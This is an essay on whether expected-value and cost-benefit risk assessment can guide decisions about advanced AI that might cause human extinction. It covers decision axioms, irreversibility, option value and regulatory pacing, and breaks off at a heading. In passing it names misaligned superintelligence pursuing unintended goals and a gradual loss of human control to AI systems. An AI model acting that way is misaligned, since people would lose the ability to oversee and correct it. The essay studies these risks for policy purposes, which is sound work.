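# Expected-value risk assessment and existential risk from advanced AI

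## How expected-value risk assessment works

Expected-value risk assessment is the usual method for deciding whether a dangerous technology is worth having. An analyst lists the possible outcomes of each option, assigns each outcome a probability and a value, multiplies the two, and adds up the products for each option. The option with the highest total ranks first. Nuclear regulators, safety engineers and economists use versions of this method.

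Some philosophers, economists and lawyers doubt that expected-value risk assessment can handle existential risk from advanced AI, because the loss would be irreversible, its probability is hard to measure, and there may be no limit to how bad it would be. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The possible sources listed in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) include supervolcanic eruptions, nuclear conflict and misaligned artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities and pursues goals its makers did not intend.

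### The formula

Suppose an option can lead to outcomes 1 to n, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ that sum to 1, and values v₁ to vₙ. Then:

expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Engineers often apply the formula to losses alone. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives one common definition of risk: the probability of an undesired event multiplied by its consequences. Risk then has a unit such as euros per year. In Kasirzadeh's AI example, a language model gives incorrect medical advice 1% of the time and the average liability claim costs $500,000, so the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation.

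On these assumptions, ninety-nine in a hundred consultations cost nothing and one costs $500,000, so no single consultation costs the expected $5,000. An insurer can still use that figure because, by the law of large numbers, the average bill over many thousands of consultations settles close to it. In *Risk analysis and management. Basic concepts and principles*, Aven makes the usefulness of expected values depend on this kind of averaging. They are likely to be close to the actual total when that total is the sum of many separate projects. Someone who faces a single large gamble cannot rely on this averaging and needs another reason to go by the expected value.

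### Three questions and a fault tree

Much of risk analysis consists of finding the probabilities and values that the formula needs. Kaplan and Garrick, two engineers who worked on nuclear safety, reduced this task to three questions in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981): what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does happen? Each full answer is a triplet of a scenario, its probability and its damage, and they defined the risk of a course of action as the complete set of these triplets. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still uses the same questions, as it explains in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*.

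The probability of an accident that has never happened is hard to estimate. In 1957 a US government study, WASH-740, estimated that a reactor accident in which both the emergency cooling and the containment failed could kill 3,400 people and destroy $7 billion of property. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, officials had only a poll of experts to go on for the probability, which the experts put at around one in a million per reactor per year. The officials conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude" of this probability. Multiplying these figures gives an expected loss of 0.0034 deaths and $7,000 per reactor per year, a modest loss that depends entirely on the polled probability.

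Fault trees let analysts calculate the probability instead of polling for it. The analyst starts with an initiating event, such as a break in a pipe that carries cooling water, and draws an event tree that branches wherever a safety system either works or fails. The analyst then draws a fault tree for each safety system, tracing its failure back to the combinations of broken parts that could cause it. An AND gate marks where several parts must all fail, and the analyst multiplies their probabilities. An OR gate marks where any one failure is enough, and the analyst can add the probabilities if they are small.

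Suppose, with invented numbers, that the emergency cooling has two pumps, either of which could do the job alone, and one valve that all the water must pass through. Each pump independently fails one time in 100 when needed, and the valve sticks one time in 1,000. Both pumps fail together with probability 1/100 × 1/100, or 0.0001. Cooling fails if both pumps fail or the valve sticks, which has a probability of about 0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.0011. If a pipe of this kind breaks once in 1,000 years of reactor operation, a break followed by cooling failure occurs about 0.0011 × 0.001 = 0.0000011 times a year, or once in roughly 900,000 years. The tree also shows that a second valve in parallel would help far more than a third pump. Analysts repeat this for every initiating event they can think of and add up the frequencies of the sequences that damage the reactor core. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*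 (Lochbaum 2017) gives 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year as a typical result, or once in about 26,000 years. Later stages of the analysis estimate how much radioactivity would escape and whom it would harm.

The method's advantage is that it doesn't need a record of past meltdowns, because pumps and valves fail often enough to provide data. But multiplying 1/100 by 1/100 is correct only if the pumps fail independently. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), describes three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure. The chance that all three fail is higher than one in a billion, because a single fire or maintenance mistake could disable them together. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* therefore singles out faults that can disable more than one component at once.

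The first full study of this type, WASH-1400, directed by MIT professor Norman Rasmussen, was published in 1975. According to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history on the NRC's blog, the team developed fault trees far beyond earlier efforts, but scarce data left the results uncertain, and the executive summary presented very low accident probabilities with a confidence that hid this uncertainty. An outside review led by physicist Harold Lewis praised the methodology, and Kaplan and Garrick report that its main criticism was of the uncertainty in the results.

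Other critics objected that no list of scenarios can be complete. Kaplan and Garrick agreed and proposed an extra category, "other", for everything the analysts had not thought of. They argued that analysts can estimate its probability too, because there is always at least one piece of evidence about it, namely that no such accident has occurred in all the years of operation so far. They also denied that incompleteness is a reason to reject reactors, since any alternative to reactors will also have unlisted scenarios.

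### Expected loss, money and utility

Three different procedures go by the name of expected-value reasoning, and objections to one of them often leave the others standing.

The simplest method is expected-loss arithmetic, which multiplies deaths or damage by probability. Hansson traces this technical meaning of "risk" to WASH-1400. Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent mishap whenever the products match. They preferred to show decision-makers a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much damage. Expected-loss arithmetic also leaves out benefits. They wrote that no risk is acceptable in isolation, and that a rational person takes one only for the benefits that come with it.

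Cost-benefit analysis includes benefits in the assessment by expressing everything, including lives, in money. Hansson dates the practice to a 1950 dispute in which the US Air Force objected to a strategy that would have killed an unacceptable number of aircrew. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, had proposed the strategy and left the crews' deaths out of its calculations, which had the same effect as pricing their lives at zero. The economist Thomas Schelling, who worked at RAND, later proposed basing the price of a life on people's own choices about small risks.

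The result is the value of a statistical life, which is the sum people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. If someone would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, the value is $100,000 ÷ 0.01 = $10 million. The life is "statistical" because if a hundred such people together paid $10 million, on average one of them would live who would otherwise have died, but nobody could know which one. Schelling's approach also works when people are paid to take a risk. In Hansson's example, a person accepts a 1 in 10,000 risk of death for $400, which implies a value of $4 million. Neither figure is a price at which anyone would agree to certain death, and this limit matters when the economist Charles Jones applies the concept to AI and extinction. Rich people can also pay more than poor people to avoid the same danger, so unadjusted figures give more weight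 to rich people's preferences.

Expected utility theory is more abstract. It concerns the preferences of a rational agent, and it replaces money and deaths with utility, a measure of how strongly the agent prefers one outcome to another. Utility need not be proportional to any countable quantity. Hansson describes a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of winning €100. Its expected value in money is €50, but its owner may think it worth only €30. The theory can account for this valuation if €30 has half the utility of €100 for the owner.

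The same freedom applies to disasters. A 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies gives 0.001 expected deaths, and a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die gives 0.0005, so minimising expected deaths means choosing the second gamble. Hansson uses these figures to criticise the version of expected utility that adds up deaths and counts each one equally. A person who regards the loss of fifty people as more than a hundred times as bad as the loss of one can prefer the first gamble and still maximise expected utility. Whether a moral theory should weigh deaths this way is a separate dispute.

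### The axioms of expected utility theory

The classic argument for ranking options by probability-weighted utility comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In 1944 they proved that if a person's preferences among gambles obey four conditions, or axioms, then one can assign utilities to outcomes so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must therefore reject at least one of the axioms. Conversely, any preferences that can be represented this way obey all four. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson explain the axioms in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015).

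Completeness means that, for any two options, the person judges either that one is better or that they are equally good. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a person must be able to rank two more literate people against two more people who reach the age of sixty. Someone who cannot put a single number on the chance of an AI catastrophe may also be unable to rank building the system against not building it.

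Transitivity, the least disputed of the four in debates about catastrophe, requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Someone who accepted the first two rankings but preferred A to C would be willing to trade A for B, then B for C, and then pay a little to get A back. Each such circuit would leave them with the original option and less money.

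Under the independence axiom, the outcomes two gambles share should not affect the choice between them. The economist Maurice Allais found cases in which many people's choices violate this axiom. Suppose one of 100 tickets is drawn at random. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many people take the certain money. The second choice removes the $2,400 on those 66 tickets from both options, which leaves $2,400 on 34 tickets or $2,500 on 33. Many of the same people now choose the $2,500. Independence rules out this switch because both options lost the same thing. People who think a rational agent may give extra weight to certainty, or to the worst possible outcome, will want to drop the axiom.

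Continuity is the axiom that matters most for extinction. It says that for any bad, middling and good outcomes, there is some probability at which a gamble between the bad and the good is exactly as attractive as getting the middling one for sure. It follows that a small enough chance of any outcome, however terrible, can be worth taking for a modest gain. Many people balk at this when the bad outcome is their own death and the gain is $10. Yet, as Steele and Stefánsson observe, the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, despite the very small chance of being killed by a car. The example is a good defence of continuity for ordinary risks to one person, but it doesn't settle whether the extinction of everyone belongs on the same scale.

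### A technology worth +20 or −100

A small example will serve for the rest of the discussion. A society can build a new technology or abstain. If the technology is safe, it yields +20. If it is catastrophic, it yields −100. Abstaining yields 0. The units could be trillions of dollars in a cost-benefit analysis or units of utility in decision theory, and the arithmetic would be the same. With p as the probability of catastrophe, the expected value of building is:

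20(1 − p) − 100p = 20 − 120p

This equals zero when p = 20/120, or 1/6. At this break-even probability of catastrophe, building and abstaining have the same expected value.

| Probability of catastrophe | Expected value of building | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +14 | Build |
| 0.1 | +8 | Build |
| 1/6 | 0 | Neither |
| 0.2 | −4 | Abstain |
| 0.5 | −40 | Abstain |

At p = 0.1 the method recommends building, although there is a one in ten chance of a loss five times the size of the prize. The society will get either +20 or −100, never the expected value of +8, and if the catastrophe is final, there will be no later rounds over which results could average out. Insurers can trust expected values because their results average out over many policies. That reason is missing here, so the recommendation has to rest on the axioms. The continuity axiom guarantees that at some probability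 of catastrophe, building is exactly as good as abstaining, which is the middle outcome. In this example that probability is 1/6.

For any benefit B and loss L, the break-even probability is B/(B + L). With a benefit of 20, raising the loss from 100 to 1,000 lowers the threshold from about 17% to about 2%, and a loss of 10,000 lowers it to 0.2%. If the benefit doubles to 40 while the loss stays at 100, the threshold rises to about 29%. Two people who agree about how dangerous a technology is can therefore reach opposite verdicts because they disagree about its benefits. A rough estimate of p is enough when the whole plausible range falls on one side of the threshold. At a threshold of 17%, a range of 1% to 10% gives a clear answer, but a range of 5% to 30% does not.

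### What the method takes for granted

The calculation needs a value for p. Kaplan and Garrick held that one is always available, because they distinguished frequency, the result of repeated trials, from probability, a measure of a state of knowledge. In their illustration, "probability 0.632" means the confidence you would have that a blind draw from a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons will produce number 632 or lower. You can use the same scale for a horse race or for an event that will happen only once. *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan 1997) gives a mission to Mars as an example of such a "one shot" situation. On this view, a lack of data is the reason to use probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage supplied formal support in 1954 by proving that a person whose preferences satisfy a somewhat different set of axioms acts as though guided by one definite set of probabilities. His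 proof concerns the coherence of the person's preferences, however, and a coherent person can still be badly wrong about the world. Hansson contrasts the failure rate of a component with a long service record and experts' guesses about a new type of component, but both enter the formula in the same way.

The values must also be finite. Whether the loss is 100 or 100 billion, some probability is low enough to justify building. If the loss were infinite, any probability above zero would make the expected value of building infinitely negative, so a one-in-ten chance and a one-in-a-trillion chance would give the same answer.

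Finally, an analyst has to specify the options and when the choice is made before calculating their expected values. Kaplan and Garrick argued that a risk is acceptable only in comparison with the alternatives, and that even a small risk is unacceptable if the same benefit is available more safely. In the example, the society chooses once between two options. It cannot build a weaker version, spend part of the +20 on safeguards, or wait five years to find out whether p is closer to 0.01 or to 0.4. The formula can also score those options, but only if the analyst adds them to the table.

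## The argument that existential risk defeats it

Critics of expected-value assessment deny that its assumptions hold when humanity's survival is at stake. Put together, their objections make the following argument about advanced AI:

1. Expected-value assessment can guide a decision only if people can correct or compensate for the losses it permits, analysts can estimate the probabilities, and every value is finite.
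2. Nobody could correct or compensate for an existential catastrophe caused by AI.
3. Nobody can estimate the probability of such a catastrophe.
4. Such a catastrophe would be infinitely bad.
5. So expected-value assessment cannot guide the decision whether to build advanced AI.

This argument is a composite, because most critics make only one or two of these points. The closest single source is Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They write about "ruin", the total failure of a system, and conclude that cost-benefit analysis does not apply to it because the costs may be infinite. They also call the harm irreversible and say that uncertainty makes sensitivity analyses, which test how far an answer moves when the inputs change, mathematically badly behaved. But they apply this to genetically modified organisms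 rather than AI, and claiming that an analysis is badly behaved is weaker than claiming that nobody can estimate a probability at all.

If premise 1 is true, any one of the next three premises is enough for the conclusion. To establish one of them, a defender has to show that an AI catastrophe would have the property it describes and that the method breaks down when an outcome has that property.

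### What would defeat the method

Irreversibility is the hardest of the three to use as a reason for rejecting expected-value assessment, because the formula works the same way whether or not anyone can repair the damage. It does remove some of the usual support for the method, since results can no longer average out over later rounds. Economists also often defend cost-benefit analysis by arguing that the winners from a policy could pay the losers and still come out ahead, but after extinction there is nobody to pay. The possibility of permanent loss also gives waiting option value, so it is a mistake to compare only "build now" with "never build". An analyst can respond to all this by entering a larger loss and adding "wait" to the options. To block that response, a critic would have to show that no finite number can express a permanent loss, or that the axioms of expected utility theory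 fail for gambles that people take only once.

Uncertainty about p is not enough to establish the probability premise. A critic also has to show that the defensible values of p fall on both sides of the break-even probability, and that nobody has a justified way to narrow or weight them.

The argument against the continuity axiom needs the loss to be infinite, because a finite loss, even a very large one, would not violate the axiom. If the loss is infinite and abstaining is perfectly safe, the method still gives an answer, which is to abstain. It gives no answer only if abstaining also carries some chance of extinction, because both options then have an expected value of minus infinity. The infinity premise also makes the premise about probability redundant, because any chance of an infinite loss, however small, leads to the same answer.

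### Jonas's ban on wagers

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas made an early, uncompromising version of this argument in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (first published in German in 1979). He thought that technology had given people the power to destroy themselves, while their ability to foresee the results lagged behind. His rule, quoted in the Claremont Review of Books' *technology philosophy and faith*, was that the existence or essence of humanity as a whole must never become "a stake in the hazards of action". This requires giving "the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss", even when the hopeful forecast has equally good grounds.

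Bertrand Guillaume (2019) explains in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* that, for Jonas, the possibility of the worst is sufficient and its probability is not decisive. Guillaume contrasts this with the precautionary principle, a family of rules that require protection before anyone has proved the harm likely. Under these rules, governments adopt provisional measures and adjust them as scientists learn more, whereas Jonas thought the uncertainty would never go away.

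Jonas did exclude "mere fearful fantasies" and asked for well-grounded possibilities of disaster, but it seems hard to tell the two apart without roughly judging how likely they are. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the rule doesn't need to compete with cost-benefit analysis. In his view, the loss of humanity would be enormous but finite, and a calculation that gave it proper weight would reject apocalyptic gambles anyway. A flat ban saves people the calculation and stops them from taking such gambles lightly. But Rendall thinks the ban must cover only a few truly apocalyptic risks. Jonas also counted nuclear reactors among the apocalyptic threats, and a ban that broad could forbid almost everything.

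Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car: you, your two closest family members and the driver. You would refuse, and so would a cost-benefit analyst. If each of the four would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, the jump costs them $400,000 in risk, a very high price for five minutes. An argument against the method needs a gamble that the calculation favours but that still seems wrong to take. Building a technology with a 90% chance of being worth +20 and a 10% chance of being worth −100 may be such a gamble.

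### Beck on calculation and compensation

The sociologist Ulrich Beck argued that the institutions that manage risk could no longer handle modern hazards. In a 2006 lecture, *Living in the world risk society*, he said global risks have three features: their causes and effects are not limited to one place, their consequences are incalculable, and nobody can compensate for them. Industrial societies could live with accidents because they could compensate for the damage. If the climate has changed irreversibly, or terrorists already have weapons of mass destruction, it is too late for compensation. Beck follows the French scholar François Ewald in concluding that prevention must then replace it.

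Beck's example of incalculability is the coolant CFC. When chemists invented it, nobody could have suspected that it would destroy the ozone layer. That hypothesis first appeared in 1974, about forty-five years later. An analyst listing the possible outcomes at the start would have left out ozone depletion, the most important one.

Beck also connects irreversibility with ignorance. When people cannot compensate for a loss, they have to consider even improbable scenarios, and they begin to fill the gaps in their knowledge with imagination and fear. But this doesn't always favour caution. Beck points to the Iraq War, which governments fought at least partly to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, although nobody could know whether terrorists would get them. Assuming that there was no danger would have rested on ignorance too. If the probabilities really are incalculable, that undermines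 the calculations of people who want to build AI as much as those of people who want to stop it.

### Ignorance as part of the definition

In *The Black Hole Challenge* (2019), the philosopher Christian Munthe defines an existential risk as a knowledge gap that includes the possibility, or some vague likelihood, of an "ultimate harm", an extremely bad and often irreversible outcome. This makes the probability premise close to true by definition. If an analyst found a precise probability of human extinction, extinction would no longer count as an existential risk in Munthe's sense. Definitions that refer only to the outcome leave open whether the premise is true.

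Munthe also observes that a knowledge gap depends on what the decision-maker needs to know. A reliable range for the number of deaths leaves a gap if the decision rule requires an exact number, but not if the rule works with ranges. So the same evidence about AI could be adequate for one decision rule but not another. Munthe wants to go beyond standard risk-cost-benefit analysis but keep parts of it, including the requirements to consider every option and to count the downsides of precaution. Without these requirements, he argues, precaution leads to paralysis. His "black hole challenge" is the related problem of how to justify any limit on spending against an ultimate harm.

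Other writers apply the point about probability directly to AI. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, note that existential catastrophes have no precedent, so arguments about them have to be theoretical, and claims about how or when they might happen are subjective and impossible to verify empirically. They call such claims challenging for standard risk analysis, but don't say that analysis is impossible, and they examine the arguments without assigning probabilities. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor state a stronger conclusion in the title of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. In a 2023 article for Nautilus, Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy argue that merely probabilistic confidence in the control of AI is unacceptable when the stakes are so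 high. Their standard is near-certainty, which no estimate of p could meet, however good the evidence.

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that researchers who study existential risk apply expected-value theory to low and highly uncertain probabilities, where it has the most pitfalls, and that the resulting numbers give a false sense of certainty. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the coming century, and don't see how anyone could evaluate its accuracy. They also argue that to calculate what preventing a catastrophe is worth, an analyst has to choose a theory of what is valuable, and that the final figure can make this personal choice look objective. Finally, they object that tiny probabilities of vast losses can dominate the calculation.

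Even so, Cremer and Kemp call expected value a useful theoretical tool. They want researchers to state their assumptions, to consider a plausibility threshold for speculative risks, and to let the public help decide which risks to take. These proposals address misuse of the method. An analyst could meet part of the complaint by publishing the break-even probability under several theories of value and letting readers judge whether the actual probability is above or below each one.

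*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives a more direct reply, based on the engineers who warned of disaster before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986. They had no large statistical trials either. Cost-benefit analysts often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities from expert opinion, and they have no alternative when doing nothing is itself one of the options. This is a good answer to anyone who insists on measured frequencies. It is less effective against the claim that the defensible estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, because having to choose does not improve the estimates.

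### Leigh's reply

Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, defended cost-benefit analysis in a May 2026 lecture that the Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He accepted that expected values are harder to use under Knightian uncertainty, in which people can name the outcomes but cannot justify probabilities for them. But he argued that giving up cost-benefit analysis altogether would mean losing "a disciplined way to reckon with the scale of the loss".

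Leigh starts from a standard formula for social welfare:

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) u(cₜ) Sₜ dt

Here u(cₜ) is the utility of consumption at time t, ρ is the discount rate, and E denotes the expected value. The survival term Sₜ equals 1 while humanity exists and 0 after extinction. An ordinary disaster lowers consumption until it recovers, whereas extinction sets Sₜ to 0 permanently.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that society has one unit of welfare a year and the discount rate is 2%. The whole future is then worth 1/0.02 = 50 units. A disaster that halves welfare for ten years removes about 4.5 units, while immediate extinction removes all 50, about eleven times as much. At a discount rate of 0.1%, the disaster removes about 5 units and extinction removes 1,000, about 200 times as much. Irreversibility makes an enormous difference to these results, and the formula accounts for it without a special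 rule. But the size of the loss depends heavily on the discount rate, and Leigh himself thinks the usual 3 to 5% is hard to reconcile with concern for the survival of future generations.

The reply is much weaker on probability. Leigh cites Ord's one in six and says that surveys of experts have produced similar figures, but Cremer and Kemp distrust numbers of this kind. A government with a disciplined account of the loss can work out how low p would have to be before building made sense, but not whether p is that low.

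### An asteroid, a species and a pandemic

The three properties often appear together in discussions of AI, but other hazards separate them.

| Hazard | Can the loss be undone? | Can analysts estimate the probability? | Could the loss be infinite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroid impact | No | Roughly | Only if extinction is infinitely bad |
| Loss of one species | No | Often | No |
| New pandemic | Humanity can recover | Poorly | No |

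Vold and Harris suggest that the clearest example of an existential risk may be an asteroid like the one that wiped out the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. Such an impact would be as final as any AI catastrophe, but astronomers can count asteroids and geologists can date craters to estimate how likely it is. Cremer and Kemp give a best guess of 0 to 0.05% per century for human extinction from all natural hazards together. At the top of that range, with eight billion people alive, the expected loss is four million deaths per century, or 40,000 a year. At $10 million per statistical life, removing the risk would be worth up to $400 billion a year, without counting future generations. The figure is crude, but a government could use it to judge a budget for asteroid defence, so the finality of extinction does not prevent the calculation. Someone who objects that $400 billion is absurdly little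 for the survival of humanity is relying on the size of the loss, perhaps on its being infinite, rather than on its finality.

The loss of a single beetle species is just as permanent, but hardly anyone would give up the world's entire income to prevent it. People weigh such losses against farms, roads and houses, and they can give permanence extra weight without giving it unlimited weight. Munthe allows that an ultimate harm need not involve humans, but requires that it destroy everything or almost everything of value, and the loss of one species falls far short of that.

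The probability of a new pandemic is hard to estimate because nobody knows which pathogen will emerge, or when. Leigh recalls that the Black Death killed around one in three Europeans and that COVID killed millions of people, despite the warnings from SARS, Ebola and other outbreaks. Those deaths could not be undone, but humanity survived. Poor estimates are less dangerous when people survive to correct them, because governments that prepared badly can prepare better for the next outbreak.

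Irreversibility and infinite disvalue are not entirely separate. A loss can be irreversible without being infinitely bad, as in the beetle example, but an infinite loss would probably be irreversible, since recovery would limit the damage.

An AI disaster could resemble either the asteroid or the pandemic. Extinction is permanent by definition, but a collapse of institutions or a loss of control over AI systems might not be. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore separates the probability of a catastrophe from the probability that the catastrophe causes a permanent loss, and requires anyone who claims irreversibility to explain why humanity could not realistically recover. Irreversibility can then be included in the calculation as another uncertain probability. If the chance of a catastrophe were 10%, and one in five such catastrophes were permanent, the resulting existential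 risk would be 2%.

Extinction caused by AI would be the same outcome as extinction caused by an asteroid, so someone who accepts cost-benefit analysis for asteroid defence but rejects it for AI cannot be relying on irreversibility or infinite disvalue. The objection must come from the probabilities, or from Munthe's distinction between threats that exist whatever people do and threats that arise from otherwise valuable activities. An asteroid has no benefits to give up, so a poor estimate of its probability affects only how much to spend on defence. With AI, a poor estimate can also change the conclusion about whether anyone should build it.

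## Irreversibility and the value of waiting

How much irreversibility matters to an expected-value assessment depends on what "irreversible" means, and people use the word for at least three different situations.

A company that spends $1 billion on a data centre cannot get the money back if demand collapses. Economists call this a sunk cost. The company is poorer, but it can invest more carefully next time.

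A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers a computer needs to run it, gives up the option of keeping them secret, because copies spread and nobody can recall them. People can still respond to misuse, for instance by repairing software that the model helps criminals attack.

Much of ordinary safety engineering depends on somebody surviving an accident, so that investigators can examine the wreckage and engineers can change the design. After extinction, nobody would be left to learn or respond. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a related case, permanent disempowerment, in which people may stay alive and even prosperous but lose every realistic way to regain influence over civilisation's direction. They might understand exactly what had gone wrong and still be unable to correct it. Disempowerment could happen without any sudden disaster if institutions handed more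 and more decisions to AI systems.

### What a now-or-never calculation leaves out

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that a now-or-never calculation undervalues waiting. Arrow and Fisher considered a natural area that a government could either develop or preserve. Development would be permanent, but a government that preserved the area could still develop it later, when it knew more about what the area was worth. An analyst who uses today's average estimates to compare developing the area with preserving it for ever leaves out the chance to decide later with better information. The result holds even if the government doesn't dislike risk and only wants the highest expected value.

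In the example of the technology worth +20 or −100, suppose the probability of catastrophe is 10%. If the society must decide now or never, deploying has an expected value of 8, compared with 0 for not deploying. Now suppose it could instead wait for a perfect test, but waiting would reduce the benefit from 20 to 15. There is a 90% chance that the test would clear the technology, and the society would gain 15. Otherwise it would abandon the technology and get 0. The expected value of waiting is therefore 0.9 × 15 = 13.5, compared with 8 for deploying immediately.

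Now suppose the test catches only 40% of dangerous technologies and clears the rest. The chance that the technology is dangerous and passes is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so waiting is worth 13.5 − 6 = 7.5. Deploying now becomes slightly better than waiting.

| Option, at a 10% probability of catastrophe | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 | 8 |
| Wait for a perfect test | 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 0 | 13.5 |
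| Wait for a test that catches 40% of dangers | 0.9 × 15 − 0.06 × 100 | 7.5 |
| Wait, learn nothing, deploy anyway | 0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 100 | 3.5 |
| Never deploy | | 0 |

The perfect test raises the value of waiting by 10, from 3.5 to 13.5. Arrow and Fisher called this gain quasi-option value, because economists already used "option value" for what people will pay to keep a park or a railway that they may never use. Most writers on technology now call it option value.

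Waiting is at least as good as deploying now only if the test detects at least 45% of dangerous technologies. If the test detected every dangerous technology but also wrongly rejected 40% of safe ones, waiting would be worth 8.1, still slightly more than deploying now.

The value of waiting also depends on the probability of catastrophe. Below about 4.8%, even a perfect test isn't worth the wait, because the society would give up a quarter of the benefit to guard against something unlikely. At 20%, deploying now has an expected value of −4, so a society that had to choose between deploying now and never deploying would abandon the technology. Waiting for the perfect test has an expected value of +12. Option value can therefore be an argument against a permanent ban as well as against haste.

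### Knowledge before exposure

The society in the example can find out whether the technology is dangerous without using it, but many technologies don't allow this. Doctors discover some side effects of a drug only after many people have taken it, and the same could be true of AI. Gans (2024) argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that learning about harms through real-world use generally favours faster adoption, because people find the problems sooner and can react. His argument is stronger if they can reverse the adoption.

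Waiting for evidence of harm before acting is sensible for a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, but it fails for a system that might kill everyone, since the evidence would arrive together with the catastrophe. Failures of weaker systems may still reveal something about stronger ones, and a developer who never deployed anything would miss them.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study the opposite case, in which society learns about the risks over time. In their model, some sectors cannot go back to the old technology once the damage appears, so every sector that adopts early adds to the damage that society may be unable to escape. They find that the best adoption path is gradual and typically convex, starting slowly and speeding up as society becomes more confident that the technology is safe.

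Acemoglu and Lensman find, counterintuitively, that faster productivity growth calls for slower adoption if the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity. An early adopter gains only today's modest benefit but may have to live with damage that grows along with the technology. Firms that don't bear all of the damage have no reason to adopt this slowly on their own. A single rule for every sector helps but generally doesn't fully correct the problem. Acemoglu and Lensman consider misuse in an economy that continues afterwards, whereas extinction would be an extreme case of irreversibility.

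*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period and can never scale it back down. The firm learns both by scaling up and by waiting. It may know more than the regulator, and its interests differ from society's because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm.

They show that the regulator's safest policy is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale in each period that the regulator adjusts as information arrives. It is safest in the sense that it gives society the best guaranteed result across every way the firm might learn and every preference of this kind that it might have. The firm is more willing to gamble than society is, so the cap restrains it when it wants to rush. If the firm goes slower than the cap allows, it probably has bad news or expects some, and society benefits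 from its caution. When the number of possible scales is finite, the adaptive speed limit is also the only policy that both offers this guarantee and leaves the regulator with reason to follow it later.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also allow for a second benefit of waiting, which is time to make the technology safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, likewise argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. He rejects the picture of AI development as "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

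Suppose the society in the running example has no test, but uses the delay for safety research and then deploys, with the benefit cut to 15. This beats deploying now if the research lowers the probability of catastrophe from 10% to below about 6.1%. If the probability stayed at 10%, the delay would only lose 5 units of benefit whenever the technology turned out to be safe. Waiting is worthwhile only if people learn something before they are exposed to the risk, whether they use that knowledge to reject a dangerous system or to repair it.

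### Sunstein's principle

In his 2006 article *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein turned the economics of option value into a rule for regulators, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this principle, when a harm would be irreversible and regulators are unsure how likely it is or when it might happen, they should be willing to pay something to keep their options open until they know more. The principle is much milder than maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, because regulators can refuse to pay for flexibility when it costs too much.

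Sunstein points out that a loss must be serious as well as irreversible to justify regulation. Time runs in one direction, so someone who spends an afternoon playing tennis has lost that afternoon forever, but nobody thinks regulators should step in.

He also pointed out that precautions can be irreversible. Money that a power company spends on cutting emissions is a sunk cost if the emissions turn out to be less harmful than scientists feared. Delaying AI could also have irreversible effects. If a delay postponed a cure by five years, the patients who died in the meantime could not be brought back. In his model of when to launch superintelligence, Nick Bostrom weighs deaths like these against the danger of launching too soon. A moratorium could also become permanent if the institutions enforcing it had reasons to keep it going.

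This undermines any simple rule of avoiding the irreversible option, because both options may be irreversible. But the two losses needn't be equal. In the example, a society that waits permanently loses 5 units of benefit, while one that deploys a dangerous technology loses 100. A society that waits can also change its mind next year. Sunstein's point requires an analyst to count permanent losses on both sides, which is possible within an expected-value calculation.

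### A rival who will not wait

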